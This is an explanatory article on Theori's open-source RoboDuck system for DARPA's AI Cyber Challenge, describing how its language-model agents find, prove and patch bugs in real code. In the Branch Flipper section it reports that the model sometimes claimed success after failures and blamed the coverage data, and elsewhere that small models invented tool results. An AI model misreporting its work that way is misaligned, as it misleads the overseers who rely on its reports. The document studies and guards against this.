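# RoboDuck: Theori's open-source release of its AI Cyber Challenge system and its write-ups of how it works

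## What Theori published, and what the release leaves out

RoboDuck is a cyber reasoning system (CRS), the usual name for a program that finds security bugs in source code, proves that they are real and writes fixes for them without human help. The security firm Theori built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2023 to 2025. All seven systems in the final used language models to some extent, but RoboDuck uses them for nearly everything, mostly as agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it plans, calls tools and reads the results until it has finished its task.

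RoboDuck came third in the final in August 2025, and Theori then published the code, a selection of the agents' logs and three posts about the design. The code is a snapshot of a contest entry, tuned to the contest's rules and generous budget.

### What the contest asked for

AIxCC followed DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which automatic systems worked on compiled programs that the organisers had written for the contest. AIxCC's targets were real open-source projects in C and Java, which DARPA drew from OSS-Fuzz, a public service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to see which ones crash it. Fuzzing a large codebase requires a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into one part of the code.

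Harnesses mattered in AIxCC even to teams that did little fuzzing, because a real flaw earned no points if no harness could reach it. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as something that allows a crash reachable through a harness.

Each task consisted of a project's source code, tools for building and running its harnesses, and a deadline. In full-mode (DARPA's term is "full-scan"), the system had to search the whole codebase. In delta-mode, it also received a code change, and only bugs that the change introduced or exposed counted. The flaw could be in old code. DARPA gives the example of a new configuration setting that enables a previously unreachable vulnerable routine. The organisers planted most of the bugs, but previously unknown bugs in the real software also counted.

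A system could submit four kinds of answer, one of which concerned SARIF reports. These are bug warnings in the standard file format for static analysis tools, which look for bugs by examining code without running it. During a task, DARPA sent out some of these warnings, a few of them false, and the system had to judge whether each was correct.

| Submission | What the system sends | Points if sent at once | Points at the deadline |
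|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability (PoV) | An input that reliably crashes the program through a harness | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | A source change that removes the bug and passes the project's functional tests | 6 | 3 |
| SARIF assessment | A verdict on whether a warning is correct, with a reason | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle | A statement that a PoV, a patch and a SARIF report concern the same bug | up to 7 | up to 5 |

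The decay is linear. A PoV or patch earns its base value times 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ twice the total time), so a patch submitted halfway through the window is worth 4.5 points. For a SARIF assessment, the clock starts when DARPA sends the warning. A correct bundle earns half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking a SARIF report. If the bundle is wrong, the team loses half that combined value instead. A system that immediately proved, patched and correctly bundled one bug, with a matching SARIF report, could collect 16 points for it, compared with 2 for the PoV alone.

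A patch also did not need a PoV from the same team, though it did have to stop every crash that any team or the organisers had found for that bug. DARPA multiplied each task's total by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. Superfluous patches counted as inaccurate, but duplicate PoVs did not. A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points. The rules rewarded speed and patches and left room for a fair amount of guessing, so RoboDuck starts writing a patch for a likely bug before it has proof that the bug is real.

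### The final, and how Theori got there

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the contest by academics and people who helped to run it. It reports that in the final, seven of the 42 entrants left their systems running for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects. Five projects had no harnesses and did not count towards the score. The other 48 were 16 full-mode and 32 delta-mode tasks, on codebases ranging from 16,000 lines (libexif, an image-metadata library) to 4.9 million (the network analyser Wireshark). Each team had $85,000 to spend on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 in credits for language models.

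DARPA cut the teams off from their own machines when the round began, so no one could intervene. The systems could reach little on the internet beyond the contest's servers and the approved model providers. Theori (2025) notes in its overview post that the amount a system spent within its budget did not affect its score. According to the slides for DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven teams spent $359,000 of their combined $945,000 budget, including $82,000 on language models.

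According to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), the firm assigned only two employees to the project, and its proposal was accepted in May 2024, only about three months before the semifinal. The semifinal's limits were much tighter than the final's: four hours per project, three mid-sized machines and $100 of model credits. By Theori's own account, RoboDuck finished first, with the most achievements and the widest range of bug types. DARPA paid each of the seven qualifying teams $2 million, regardless of rank. Theori wrote a newer system for the final between August 2024 and June 2025. It finished third, behind Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

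### The open-source rule and the licence

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required Theori and every other finalist to release both their semifinal and final systems within two weeks of the final, under an open-source licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. If a team failed to publish, DARPA could do so itself, and a team that broke the rule faced disqualification. Teams had to release all source code and other material they had made for the contest, including any models they had trained, but not intellectual property they owned before the contest began in March 2024 or commercial products their systems relied on. The language models that RoboDuck calls fall under the exemption for commercial products, so the release contains the system built around the models, and users have to buy access to the models themselves.

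According to AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*, the page that collects all seven systems, DARPA wanted them released so that security specialists and software developers would start using the technology sooner. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their work into software relevant to critical infrastructure. Theori was one of four teams to publish on 8 August 2025, the day of the results.

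Both of Theori's code repositories include a licence file. Any OSI-approved licence lets people run, study, change and redistribute the code, including commercially, but the conditions vary. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, while some others require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source under the same terms. DARPA gave teams the MIT text as a template but let them choose another licence, so anyone who wants to build a closed product on RoboDuck's code would need to check the licence in the repository.

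### What is in the release

The material sits in three repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, with four blog posts alongside.

- The repository `aixcc-afc-archive` holds the final system, with all the code that ran in the scored round. It also includes documentation (Theori suggests starting with the architecture diagram), scripts for deploying the system on Azure, test tasks, evaluation scripts and a log viewer.
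- `aixcc-asc-archive` holds the semifinal system, which Theori describes as "(hastily)" written between May and July 2024. DARPA dictated most of the repository's layout, and the README, the introductory page, is largely DARPA's as well. Theori's own code is in the folder `crs/src`.
- `aixcc-public` is the landing page. It leads to the posts, the technical report that Theori gave DARPA after the semifinal, the published logs, and sample PoVs and patches from the semifinal. When Theori first put up those samples, they covered only the web server nginx, the one challenge from its semifinal results that DARPA had then made public.
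- The first post, from September 2024, is about the semifinal. Theori published the other three on 8 August 2025: an overview of the system, a guide to designing agents, and a walk through some of the logs.

The logs, or traces, record an agent's messages, its tool calls and the results. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) introduces traces from five projects: the database engine SQLite, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, nginx, and the Java projects Apache Tika and Apache Tomcat. Theori's test runs produced more than a hundred gigabytes of logs, but it withheld most of them, partly because some describe bugs that the software's makers had not yet fixed. For Tika, Theori included every attempt at a PoV from one test run, including failures and false alarms, so that set is a better guide to ordinary behaviour than the others. The published traces come from practice rounds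 and Theori's own tests, so they do not record what RoboDuck did in the scored final.

The log viewer may be the most reusable piece for people building their own agents. It shows which agent called which, each agent's full conversation, the time between messages and the dollar cost of each message. If the user turns on a setting before a run, the viewer can also export an agent's state from just before any of its calls to a model. A developer can then load that state into Python and retry the step with a different prompt or model. DARPA's archive contains the contest's challenges, server software and scoring code, which Theori's repositories lack.

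### What it takes to run the final version

According to Theori's README for the final system, a user needs keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and two Azure model services, supplied as environment variables or as files in a folder named `tokens_etc`. RoboDuck runs in Docker, a tool that packages software into isolated containers, and the user can download Theori's image or build one from the source. One command starts the system, which then waits for tasks on a local port. With one more command, the user can send it a prepared task from the repository, such as a full-mode search of nginx.

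During the contest, RoboDuck submitted its findings to DARPA's server. Users can instead run the example competition server that DARPA published, which needs little more than a GitHub access token. RoboDuck still works without it but logs connection errors, which Theori says users can ignore unless they want to test submission. For larger jobs, the release includes scripts that set up machines on Azure. The smallest configuration puts everything on one machine, and users can scale up by adding separate hosts for fuzzing and builds. Another script replays a whole schedule of tasks, such as the second of the three practice rounds at four times the original speed.

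The main obstacle to running RoboDuck is cost. Theori warns that the code "can easily spend $1,000 or more in under an hour", because Theori tuned it for a contest with a large model budget. That must be a peak rate, since at $1,000 an hour the $50,000 of credits would have run out about two days into a six-day round. Several files in the repository assign models to the agents, and Theori recommends switching to one with less expensive models for testing. Anyone who runs RoboDuck now will probably have to edit these files anyway, because they date from the middle of 2025, when the agents that write PoVs ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4 and OpenAI's o3.

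### What is missing or frozen

The repository has everything that ran in the final, but not everything Theori used to prepare for it. Theori says that internal code for testing and evaluation may be missing. Some of the released evaluation scripts also depend on Theori's own infrastructure. The automatic nightly runs send results to the company's cloud storage, and according to the instructions for the results dashboard, readers should ask for access on its Slack. Outsiders can run the evaluations locally and read the log files, but without Theori's past results they have no baseline for judging whether a change to a prompt or a model has made the system better or worse.

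Some parts also depend on private data, such as Docker images in Theori's own registry. The ready-made image may therefore be unavailable, and a build from source could fail if it relies on another private image. Theori knew of such problems, and of possible bugs and outdated instructions, but left them in to keep the repository an accurate record of what it submitted.

Theori says in the README that it will not provide support, fix bugs or add features, and it made the repository read-only on 6 February 2026. People can still copy the code and change their copy, but they cannot report problems or propose fixes there. Theori asks anyone who wants to run such a system commercially to contact it, and has moved its own development to a commercial line called Xint. Its *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) referred readers to Xint on the day of the release, and Theori announced a product named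 Xint Code in December 2025. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin and colleagues (2026), working outside Theori, set out to make the finalists' systems usable beyond the contest.

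## How RoboDuck finds, proves and patches a bug

RoboDuck's pipeline works on bug candidates, which are written descriptions of suspected bugs that it has yet to prove. It collects candidates from several sources, discards most of them, and tries to prove and patch the rest at the same time. Theori describes this process in its own posts. Zhang and colleagues provide a check on that description, with which they mostly agree, because they profiled each finalist mainly from the features enabled in its submitted code.

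### Why language models come first

RoboDuck has what Theori calls an "LLM-first" design, in which language models work on every part of the problem and fuzzing and conventional static analysis serve as backup. Theori chose this design even though its staff knew the older methods well and some had been on the team that won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge with its system Mayhem. Theori says this was the most interesting kind of system to build, it would get better "for free" as models improved, and agents already looked promising for security work when DARPA announced AIxCC in 2023. In its post on the semifinal, Theori also mentions its limited computing resources.

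The second reason applies only where the model is the weak point. A better model does not help if the target program fails to build or a disk fills up.

### Finding candidates

RoboDuck's conventional analyser is Infer, an open-source tool from Meta. It tracks values through a program and across function calls to find null-pointer dereferences, out-of-bounds accesses and overflows. Theori chose it because it supports several languages and needs no project-specific rules. However, Infer has to hook into the compilation process. This was simple enough for C but not for Java, and Theori left Infer out of the Java side.

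Infer generally reports an operation when it cannot prove the operation is safe. About 99.9% of its reports in Theori's workflow were false positives. It also missed real bugs, partly because of faults in its overflow checks, some of which Theori fixed.

RoboDuck also uses language models to look for bugs directly in the source code. Theori considered agents impractical for searching codebases of this size, so the model analyzes each piece of code in a single request, with no tools or follow-up. In one mode, the request contains one function and little else. In the other, it contains several whole source files, grouped so that related code appears together and the model can find bugs that involve more than one function. Each mode uses two different models.

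These readings found several bugs that conventional tools had missed, but they too raise many false alarms. They don't require building the program, unlike almost everything else RoboDuck does. Theori's post refers readers to the source code for details such as the prompts and how files are grouped. The blogger cr0nu3 identifies the relevant file as `crs/analysis/full.py` in *Roboduck LLM Fuzzer Review, How the Theori Team Builds Effective AI Agents*.

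RoboDuck has much less code to read in delta-mode, so it can use agents. Two agents work in parallel. One gets the complete code change, and the other gets a version without the files that the compiler never uses, as Zhang and colleagues confirm from the code. The shorter version removes distractions, and the complete one is there in case the filtering removes something relevant. Theori reports far fewer false positives in delta-mode than in full-mode.

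Theori deliberately kept RoboDuck's fuzzing simple. RoboDuck runs libFuzzer, a standard fuzzer, on the harnesses each project supplies, starting with sample inputs that Theori collected from public sources before the contest. Four of the other finalists added their own fuzzers, according to Zhang and colleagues, but Theori did not. Because a crash comes without an explanation, RoboDuck does not immediately treat it as a bug candidate. It first groups crashes by their call stacks and then by which existing patches stop them. An agent then writes a report for each remaining group and checks whether it matches a bug the system has already recorded.

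### Branch Flipper: getting the fuzzer unstuck

A fuzzer like libFuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and mutates it further. It stalls at conditions that random changes rarely satisfy, such as a test for an exact string. Kim's *Branch Flipper* describes the agent Theori built to get past these conditions.

Branch Flipper uses the static analyser Joern to map which functions call which. It then looks for functions the fuzzer has reached that call at least one function it hasn't. Early in a run there can be more than 10,000 of these an hour, far too many for a language model to handle. So the system waits a while, in case the fuzzer gets through by itself, and uses a one-sentence prompt to ask a model whether the blocked branch is reachable. It ranks the remaining branches by how much unvisited code lies beyond them.

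For each branch it attempts, the agent receives an input that already reaches the right function, decoded into labelled fields. It only has to satisfy the last condition while preserving the ones already met. The agent writes a Python script that produces a new input, and the system runs that input and measures which lines execute. If the attempt fails, the system gives the agent the executed lines that came closest to the branch, and the agent tries again. Kim observed that after several failures the model sometimes responded that it had succeeded and that the coverage measurement was wrong. The system now requires at least one more attempt whenever the coverage data show a failure.

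Kim ran Branch Flipper for 24 hours on 12 projects, starting from OSS-Fuzz's public inputs. It got through 21 of the 116 branches it tried, or 18%. The agent reported ten more successes that did not appear in the coverage data. Some of those may be real, because Joern and the coverage tool sometimes give different line numbers, so Kim puts the success rate between 18% and 27%. The lower figure seems safer because the model tends to report success too readily.

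Branch Flipper also helped with proving bugs. On 18 known vulnerabilities, the agent that writes PoVs succeeded on 12 without the tool and 15 with it, while the model cost fell from $17 to $11. Four bugs went from failure to success, and one went from success to failure. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because there is only one reported result per bug.

### Filtering out the false alarms

A full-mode search can produce tens of thousands of reports, nearly all of them wrong. RoboDuck filters them in two stages, a very cheap one and a fairly expensive one.

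In the first stage, a model reads one report and judges whether the bug is real by answering with a single token (a word or piece of a word), either "likely" or "unlikely". RoboDuck turns this judgment into a score between 0 and 1, using the model's token probabilities rather than the answer itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token before producing one, and some providers return the logarithms of those probabilities. If the logarithm for "likely" is −0.22, the probability is e^−0.22, or about 0.8. RoboDuck draws several samples for each report because the same request can give slightly different numbers. Theori attributes this to the scheduling of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token.

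Unlike a yes-or-no answer, the score allows reports to be ranked. This is useful because almost all of them are unlikely to be real bugs, but one might have a 30% chance and another 1%.

In the second stage, an agent that can browse the source code studies the highest-scoring 20%. Theori's logs call this agent VulnAnalyzer. It decides whether each report is valid and adds detail to the valid ones for the agents that come later. Scoring costs about $0.001 per report, and the agent's study costs about $0.50. For 10,000 reports, the arithmetic is:

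| Step | Reports | Cost per report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every report | 10,000 | $0.001 | $10 |
| Study the top 20% with an agent | 2,000 | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Both stages together | | | $1,010 |
| Study every report with an agent, without scoring | 10,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 |

The filter cuts the bill by about 80%, but a project with 10,000 reports would still cost $1,010 before any agent had tried to prove or patch anything. That is more than the project's share of the $50,000 in model credits, which came to about $940 for each of the 53 projects in the final. RoboDuck therefore also caps spending on each task, which can end the second stage before it gets through the top 20%. Theori spent only about $11,500 on models during the final, according to Zhang and colleagues, though its system stopped working with three of the seven phases left.

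The drawback is that the agent never studies the other 80%. If all 10,000 reports came from Infer, about ten would describe real bugs, and each would have to score in the top 2,000 to be studied. Theori's post gives no figure for how many real bugs the scoring discards. The cutoff is easy to adjust, though, and studying 30% instead of 20% would cost another $500.

### Proving a bug

A candidate that passes both filters goes to the agents that write PoVs. Their first difficulty is the input format, because each harness splits a block of raw bytes in its own way, perhaps into a username, a password and a message. An agent that has to work out this format while also trying to trigger a bug can easily fail at either.

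RoboDuck therefore has a separate agent write an "input encoder" for each harness, a Python function that turns meaningful values into the bytes the harness expects. The agent tests the encoder separately, for example by encoding a known username, pausing the program in a debugger and checking that the name has arrived in the right variable. RoboDuck then saves the encoder and reuses it for every later bug that involves the same harness, so an error in the encoder affects every attempt that relies on it.

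Kim found that models sometimes wrote encoders that did almost nothing. The one for the image library libpng passed its input through without adding even the standard PNG header. Kim also tried having the model describe the format in Kaitai Struct, a language for specifying binary formats, and having a compiler generate the code from that description. On ten harnesses, the Kaitai descriptions got 91% of the fields right on average, compared with 73% for plain Python. Both methods failed on an eleventh harness, which used its input to seed a random-number generator. Kaitai had no advantage in producing PoVs, as each method succeeded on 12 of the 18 bugs tested, though not the same 12.

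According to Kim's report, Branch Flipper chooses between the two methods at random. Zhang and colleagues list only Python decoders for RoboDuck, so the Kaitai version may not have run in the final.

Once an encoder is ready, three copies of the PoV agent start on the same bug, each with a different model: Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 or OpenAI's o3. Each copy can call other agents to answer questions about the source code or to run a debugger. When one produces an input that crashes the program, RoboDuck stops the other two. Running all three at once can cost up to three times as much as a single attempt, but the contest rewarded speed rather than low spending. A user in less of a hurry could run the models one after another, starting with the cheapest.

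The fuzzer and the PoV agents also use each other's output. Zhang and colleagues found that RoboDuck can split the job into reaching the vulnerable code and then making it crash, and that the agents use the fuzzer's results. The fuzzer, in turn, uses every input an agent tries, including the failures, as a starting point. Theori saw cases where the fuzzer mutated one of these inputs into a crash before the agent produced one, so fuzzing contributes to bugs that the models found even if it is the backup in this design.

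Running the input is a strong check against false claims, but it can also reject valid inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe a bug planted in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, which causes a crash only when the same input is run a second time. DARPA's organisers ran each input 100 times by default, while systems that ran each input only once discarded valid PoVs.

### Patching, with or without proof

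RoboDuck sends each surviving candidate to the patching agents and the PoV agents at the same time. This wastes money when the candidate is false, but the scoring favoured early patches.

Theori wrote most of the patcher in mid-2024 and describes it as much like a modern coding agent. One agent analyses the cause of the bug, another answers questions about the code, and a third writes the fix as a diff, a list of lines to remove and add. A diff can't be applied if it does not match the file, so RoboDuck uses a sequence-alignment function to find where the lines belong and correct small mismatches. The patched program then has to build, pass the project's own tests and survive every PoV RoboDuck has for the bug.

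If RoboDuck writes a patch before any PoV exists, that last test has no PoV to run. When a PoV or a crash from the fuzzer arrives later, RoboDuck runs it against the existing patch. If the program still crashes, RoboDuck starts patching again, and the new patch must also pass on the input that the old one failed on.

Among the other finalists, four calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover all their known PoVs, to avoid submitting two fixes for one flaw, and two briefly fuzzed the patched program to see if it still broke. Zhang and colleagues list neither feature for RoboDuck.

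RoboDuck sometimes fails to produce a PoV, because a bug can be obvious in the source and still very hard to trigger. It waits at least 45 minutes before submitting a patch without a PoV, which gives the PoV agents time to confirm or refute the bug. Teams had 12 hours for a full-mode task and six for a delta-mode task, so under the contest's formula a 45-minute wait reduced a patch's value by only about 3% and 6%, respectively.

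The second condition depends on RoboDuck's record with patches that a PoV has confirmed. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a rival's summary of interviews with the seven teams, reports that Theori built a mathematical model of the risk and allowed up to two unproved patches for each confirmed one. Trail of Bits had not seen the code when it published this. Zhang and colleagues had seen it, and they confirm that whether RoboDuck submits unproved patches depends on its earlier success with PoVs, but they don't give the ratio.

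The gamble was attractive to Theori because wrong patches would lose few points and a correct one could gain many. Suppose RoboDuck has one correct PoV and one correct patch on a task, worth 8 points if both are prompt. Submitting two more patches that were both wrong would lower its accuracy to one half and reduce its score by 6%, or half a point. If one of the two were correct, it would gain nearly 6 points. Ignoring bundles, submitting the pair raises its expected score if the chance that one is correct is above about 8%. The risk grows if "confirmed" patches also turn out to be wrong or duplicated. RoboDuck ended the final with the largest accuracy penalty, in points, of any team.

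### Judging SARIF warnings and bundling the results

RoboDuck also uses its database of bug candidates to assess the warnings it receives as SARIF reports. For each report, it looks for a candidate that describes the same bug, then submits the verdict "correct" if it finds one and "incorrect" if it doesn't. If a matching candidate turns up later, RoboDuck changes its answer to "correct" but loses some points for time and accuracy.

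Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits responded to a warning only when it matched a PoV, so they could not mark any as false. Five of the 13 warnings in the final were false, and RoboDuck's method could earn points for those. However, the method treats a failure to find a bug as evidence that there is none, and the reliability of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

Bundling mostly means recording which PoVs, patches and SARIF reports belong together. A patch that RoboDuck wrote in response to a PoV is already linked to it. If an unproved patch later gains a PoV, RoboDuck links the two, and the candidate database connects patches to SARIF reports. Teams could revise their bundles without penalty until the deadline, so late evidence was still useful.

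### The machinery underneath

A single Python process manages all of this work, with thousands of jobs running at once. It controls access to scarce resources, mainly the model providers' services and the Docker containers where RoboDuck builds and runs programs.

The containers run on separate machines so that a heavy build cannot take resources from the main process. Theori fixed the number of machines in advance instead of using a system such as Kubernetes that can add and remove them on demand. This made costs predictable and meant that jobs did not have to wait for new machines to start. It also left less to go wrong in a contest where no engineer could step in. However, RoboDuck has to send large amounts of data between machines, which the final version does by copying archive files over the network.

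RoboDuck may need many builds of a single project: one with debugging information, one that records coverage, one for Infer, one for each sanitizer (a tool that makes a program crash on memory errors and similar faults) and one for each attempted patch. It prepares some builds in advance to save time, makes others only when an agent needs them, and stores the results for reuse. Theori says that managing these builds was possible only because OSS-Fuzz had already packaged the projects.

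Theori says the main failures it dealt with came from this supporting code, not from the basic approach. Wireshark could cause such a failure. Zhang and colleagues calculate that its 47 harnesses take up about 20.9 GB each, or roughly a terabyte in total, which is enough to exhaust the disk or memory of a contestant's machines. They suspect that RoboDuck had trouble with the Wireshark tasks.

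## What Theori learned about building agents, and what the logs show

Agents do most of RoboDuck's judging, proving and patching, and they can go wrong at any step. According to Theori's design guide, agents suit tasks that have no efficient algorithm but that people can solve reliably through intuition and reasoning, such as writing an input that triggers a known bug. An agent can't read the whole codebase first, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and uses even less of it well. The agent therefore starts with the essentials and calls tools to fetch anything else it needs.

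Theori compares this to finding a way through a maze. Each step offers many directions, most of which lead to dead ends, and every turn carries some risk of a mistake. The maze's shape depends partly on the goal and partly on the prompts, the tools and the required form of the answer, all of which the developer controls. Theori's four rules are ways to change the maze so that more paths lead out.

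### Split the task

The developer first breaks the task into simpler parts that together solve it, and builds an agent for each. Theori considers this the most effective rule. If the main agent needs a part repeatedly, that part becomes a sub-agent, which the main agent calls like any other tool.

PovProducer, the agent that writes PoVs, has three such helpers. One studies the harness and writes the input encoder. Another, SourceQuestions, answers plain-language questions about the code. The third, DynamicDebug, uses a debugger to find out why an input fails to trigger the bug. PovProducer cannot read the source or operate the debugger itself. It gets back only the helper's answer, so search results and debugger output don't fill up its context. Each helper sees only the instructions for its own job.

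Splitting a task into parts helps most when the system can check each part separately. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each turn. It will finish a 40-turn task about 30% of the time. Splitting the task into four ten-turn parts doesn't change that by itself, because all four still have to succeed. But each part succeeds about 74% of the time, and if the system can recognise a failed part and retry it once, the overall rate rises to about 75%. RoboDuck can check an input encoder this way, but an answer about source code is harder to check, and a wrong one could mislead the main agent.

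Splitting a task can also rule out shortcuts that would have solved it all at once. Theori thinks the added reliability is usually worth it. Trail of Bits, which finished second, relied on splitting even more heavily. According to Zhang and colleagues, its engineers arranged subtasks in fixed workflows and used models only where conventional tools fell short. They avoided high-end reasoning models, believing mid-tier ones were good enough for well-defined problems. PovProducer, by contrast, decides when to call each helper. The two systems differed in too many other ways for their placings to show which approach is better.

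### Restrict the tools

Choosing the tools took Theori more time than any other part of building the agents. In Theori's procedure, the developer first imagines being the agent, with only its information and tools. If there is no reasonable way to reach the goal, the developer adds the fewest tools that would provide one. The developer then runs the agent on many examples and looks for predictable mistakes. In those cases, the developer can narrow a tool or make it return an error. If the agent should always start with a particular tool, the prompt should tell it to.

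Most of RoboDuck's agents could in theory work with two tools, one to write files and one to run shell commands. But a shell gives an agent many ways to fail. Theori's example is a search for the word "main" in the Linux source code, which returns 9 MB of text. At roughly four characters per token, that is more than two million tokens, enough to overflow the agent's context. Even a sensible command may print a whole file when the agent needs only one function. Finding every caller of a function can take several commands, and the agent can fail at each one.

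Theori therefore gave SourceQuestions three tools for reading code:

- `read_definition` takes the name of a function or other symbol and returns its definition.
- `find_references` lists the lines that mention a name, with the file, line number and enclosing definition for each.
- `read_source` shows about 50 lines around a given line. Its documentation discourages the agent from using it when a more specific tool would do.

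The error messages also guide the agent. If a name has several definitions, `read_definition` returns the information the agent needs to pick one. If `find_references` finds too many results, it returns only a short message with instructions to narrow the search, so a search for "main" uses just one turn. If `find_references` finds nothing in its index, it falls back on a plain text search. But someone has to build and maintain that index, and RoboDuck needs different software to do this for different projects.

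### Ask for structured answers

Agents often have to return structured data, such as a list of bugs with several details for each. Theori used two methods. In one, the agent writes its answer between XML-style tags, and a lenient parser sends any errors back for correction. In the other, the agent finishes by calling a "terminate" tool with its answer as the arguments. With either method, developers can test the agent automatically by comparing individual fields with the expected values.

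The agent sees the required format from the start, so the format can influence how the agent works. Theori suggests including some fields the developer never intends to read, because filling them in makes the agent consider something it might otherwise skip.

RoboDuck's agent for reviewing code changes fills in four fields for each bug: the function, the file, a description and the "conditions" for triggering it. The conditions must explain how data travel from the harness to the bug and what requirements the input must meet. Later agents use this field, but its main purpose is to make the reviewing agent consider whether a harness can reach the bug.

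In Theori's example, a change to nginx contained three bugs, and the agent found all three without a false alarm. Two were buffer overflows, in which nginx copied addresses from a request into a fixed amount of memory without checking their length. The third was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. Here nginx deleted the first entry in a list of banned addresses but kept a pointer to it. To fill in the conditions for that bug, the agent had to work out a sequence of requests. Theori doesn't compare this agent with one that lacked the extra field, so the example doesn't show how many false alarms the field prevents.

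### Adapt to the model

The fourth rule is to learn each model's habits and adjust the prompts and tools to suit. This advice will go out of date fastest, because its remarks about Claude, OpenAI's o-series and o4-mini describe the models of August 2025, when Theori published it.

| Problem | Remedy | Models it concerned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps making the same mistake | Add a rule to the prompt or, better, a tip about what to do instead | Worked best with Claude models, which could follow many rules at once |
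| The agent stops calling tools with work still to do | Use the provider's setting that forces a tool call, with a "terminate" tool for finishing | Worked well with the o-series and helped smaller models most |
| The agent has enough information but won't finish | Insert a message telling it to finish once its context reaches a certain length | Some models, such as o4-mini |
| PovProducer keeps failing | Tell it to think of three possible reasons and test each with the debugging sub-agent | Not tied to one model |

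About a third of RoboDuck's agents used forced tool calls. Without them, some small models wrote out imaginary tool calls and made up the results, which almost guaranteed failure. The o-series models handled the restriction well because they could still reason in hidden text before each call. Theori sent agents few messages mid-task, because progress is hard to measure and an interruption can derail an agent that is close to succeeding.

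Anyone who puts a newer model into the released code also inherits these workarounds, some of which may no longer help. The prompts also lack advice on particular classes of bug. Zhang and colleagues found such advice in the four other finalists that had PoV-writing agents, but list none for RoboDuck.

### An integer overflow in FreeRDP

Readers can partly check this advice against the traces Theori published. Theori picked them from a much larger set for their interesting features, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate, but they show how the agents worked together in particular runs. In each run, RoboDuck had the source code but not its history, no person chose which bugs to pursue, and the PoV agents received nothing from the fuzzer.

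The most informative trace concerns FreeRDP, which has about 500,000 lines of C. For a practice round, the organisers planted bugs in a copy of the code. RoboDuck also found a real bug they hadn't planted, in code that reads information about a client's monitors. FreeRDP's developers had already fixed this bug, so it wasn't a new discovery. But they fixed it after the organisers copied the code and after the model's training data ended, so the model had probably not seen it described.

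The bug was a signed integer overflow. A signed 32-bit number can range from about -2.1 billion to 2.1 billion, and a calculation overflows if its result falls outside that range. The original warning came from Infer and included little more than a function, a line number, the type of bug, and a subtraction in which Infer couldn't determine limits for either number. It didn't show how an input might reach that line.

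PovProducer first asked SourceQuestions about the bug and then about which harness could reach it. It requested an input encoder for that harness, but the encoder did very little, so PovProducer had to work out most of the format itself, which took most of the effort. It noted that the protocol's opening message would be hard to build by hand and looked for existing test cases to modify. It found none, so it tried a minimal input to see what would happen.

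Several calls to SourceQuestions failed because the sub-agent ran out of turns before answering. PovProducer usually got past this by asking a simpler or more specific question. DynamicDebug was more useful. When PovProducer asked it, rather vaguely, whether an input reached the right function and what went wrong on the way, it replied that the program had rejected the input early because a standard identifier was missing, and explained where the identifier belonged. RoboDuck had no internet search, so the model had to rely on its existing knowledge of the protocol.

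PovProducer triggered the overflow after about 40 minutes and $4.25 in model costs. Theori's fuzzer had never found it, despite running for many hours on many cores and starting with a set of inputs from OSS-Fuzz. Only inputs written by a model reached that part of FreeRDP. This fits Trail of Bits' view that Theori's agents had an advantage with complex formats, such as binary protocols.

However, finding such a bug would typically cost more than $4.25, because RoboDuck detected this overflow in several test runs but rarely triggered it. If each attempt cost $4.25 and one in ten succeeded, each PoV would cost about $42.50. The $4.25 also appears to leave out the cost of the two other agents that RoboDuck runs in parallel.

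The failed calls led Theori to warn that "success alone is not a sufficient indicator of overall health". A broken component often stops an ordinary program, but an agent may find a way around it, so the fault shows up only as extra time and cost. A test that checked only for a PoV would have counted this run as a complete success. Developers also need to track how often each sub-agent fails to answer, and how many turns and dollars a success takes. A component can also improve without improving the overall result. In Kim's experiment with input encoders, more accurate encoders did not produce more PoVs. Two members of Theori's team discussed the system's possible brittleness and the importance of testing in CTF Radiooo's podcast episode *Theori's AIxCC Final Submission* (July 2025).

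### A planted backdoor and two bugs in SQLite

The same version of FreeRDP contained a backdoor that the organisers had designed to be hard for an automatic system to understand or trigger. It was buried in meaningless comments and let a malicious server run its own code on the user's computer. RoboDuck identified it as a backdoor on its first reading of the source. The scoring step gave the report the highest possible score for $0.004, and VulnAnalyzer spent about $0.80 tracing a path from the harness and listing the conditions for a crash. PovProducer then triggered the backdoor with little difficulty. The disguise may have made it easier to find, since such odd code stands out to a model that reads everything.

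FreeRDP printed about 60 kB of text as it crashed. RoboDuck withheld this text to protect the agent's context and told the agent to try another approach, so the agent never saw that it had succeeded. But the conventional code around the agent had already detected the crash, so it saved the input and stopped the run. Theori had left the decision to save and stop to this code, which didn't depend on what the agent saw or concluded.

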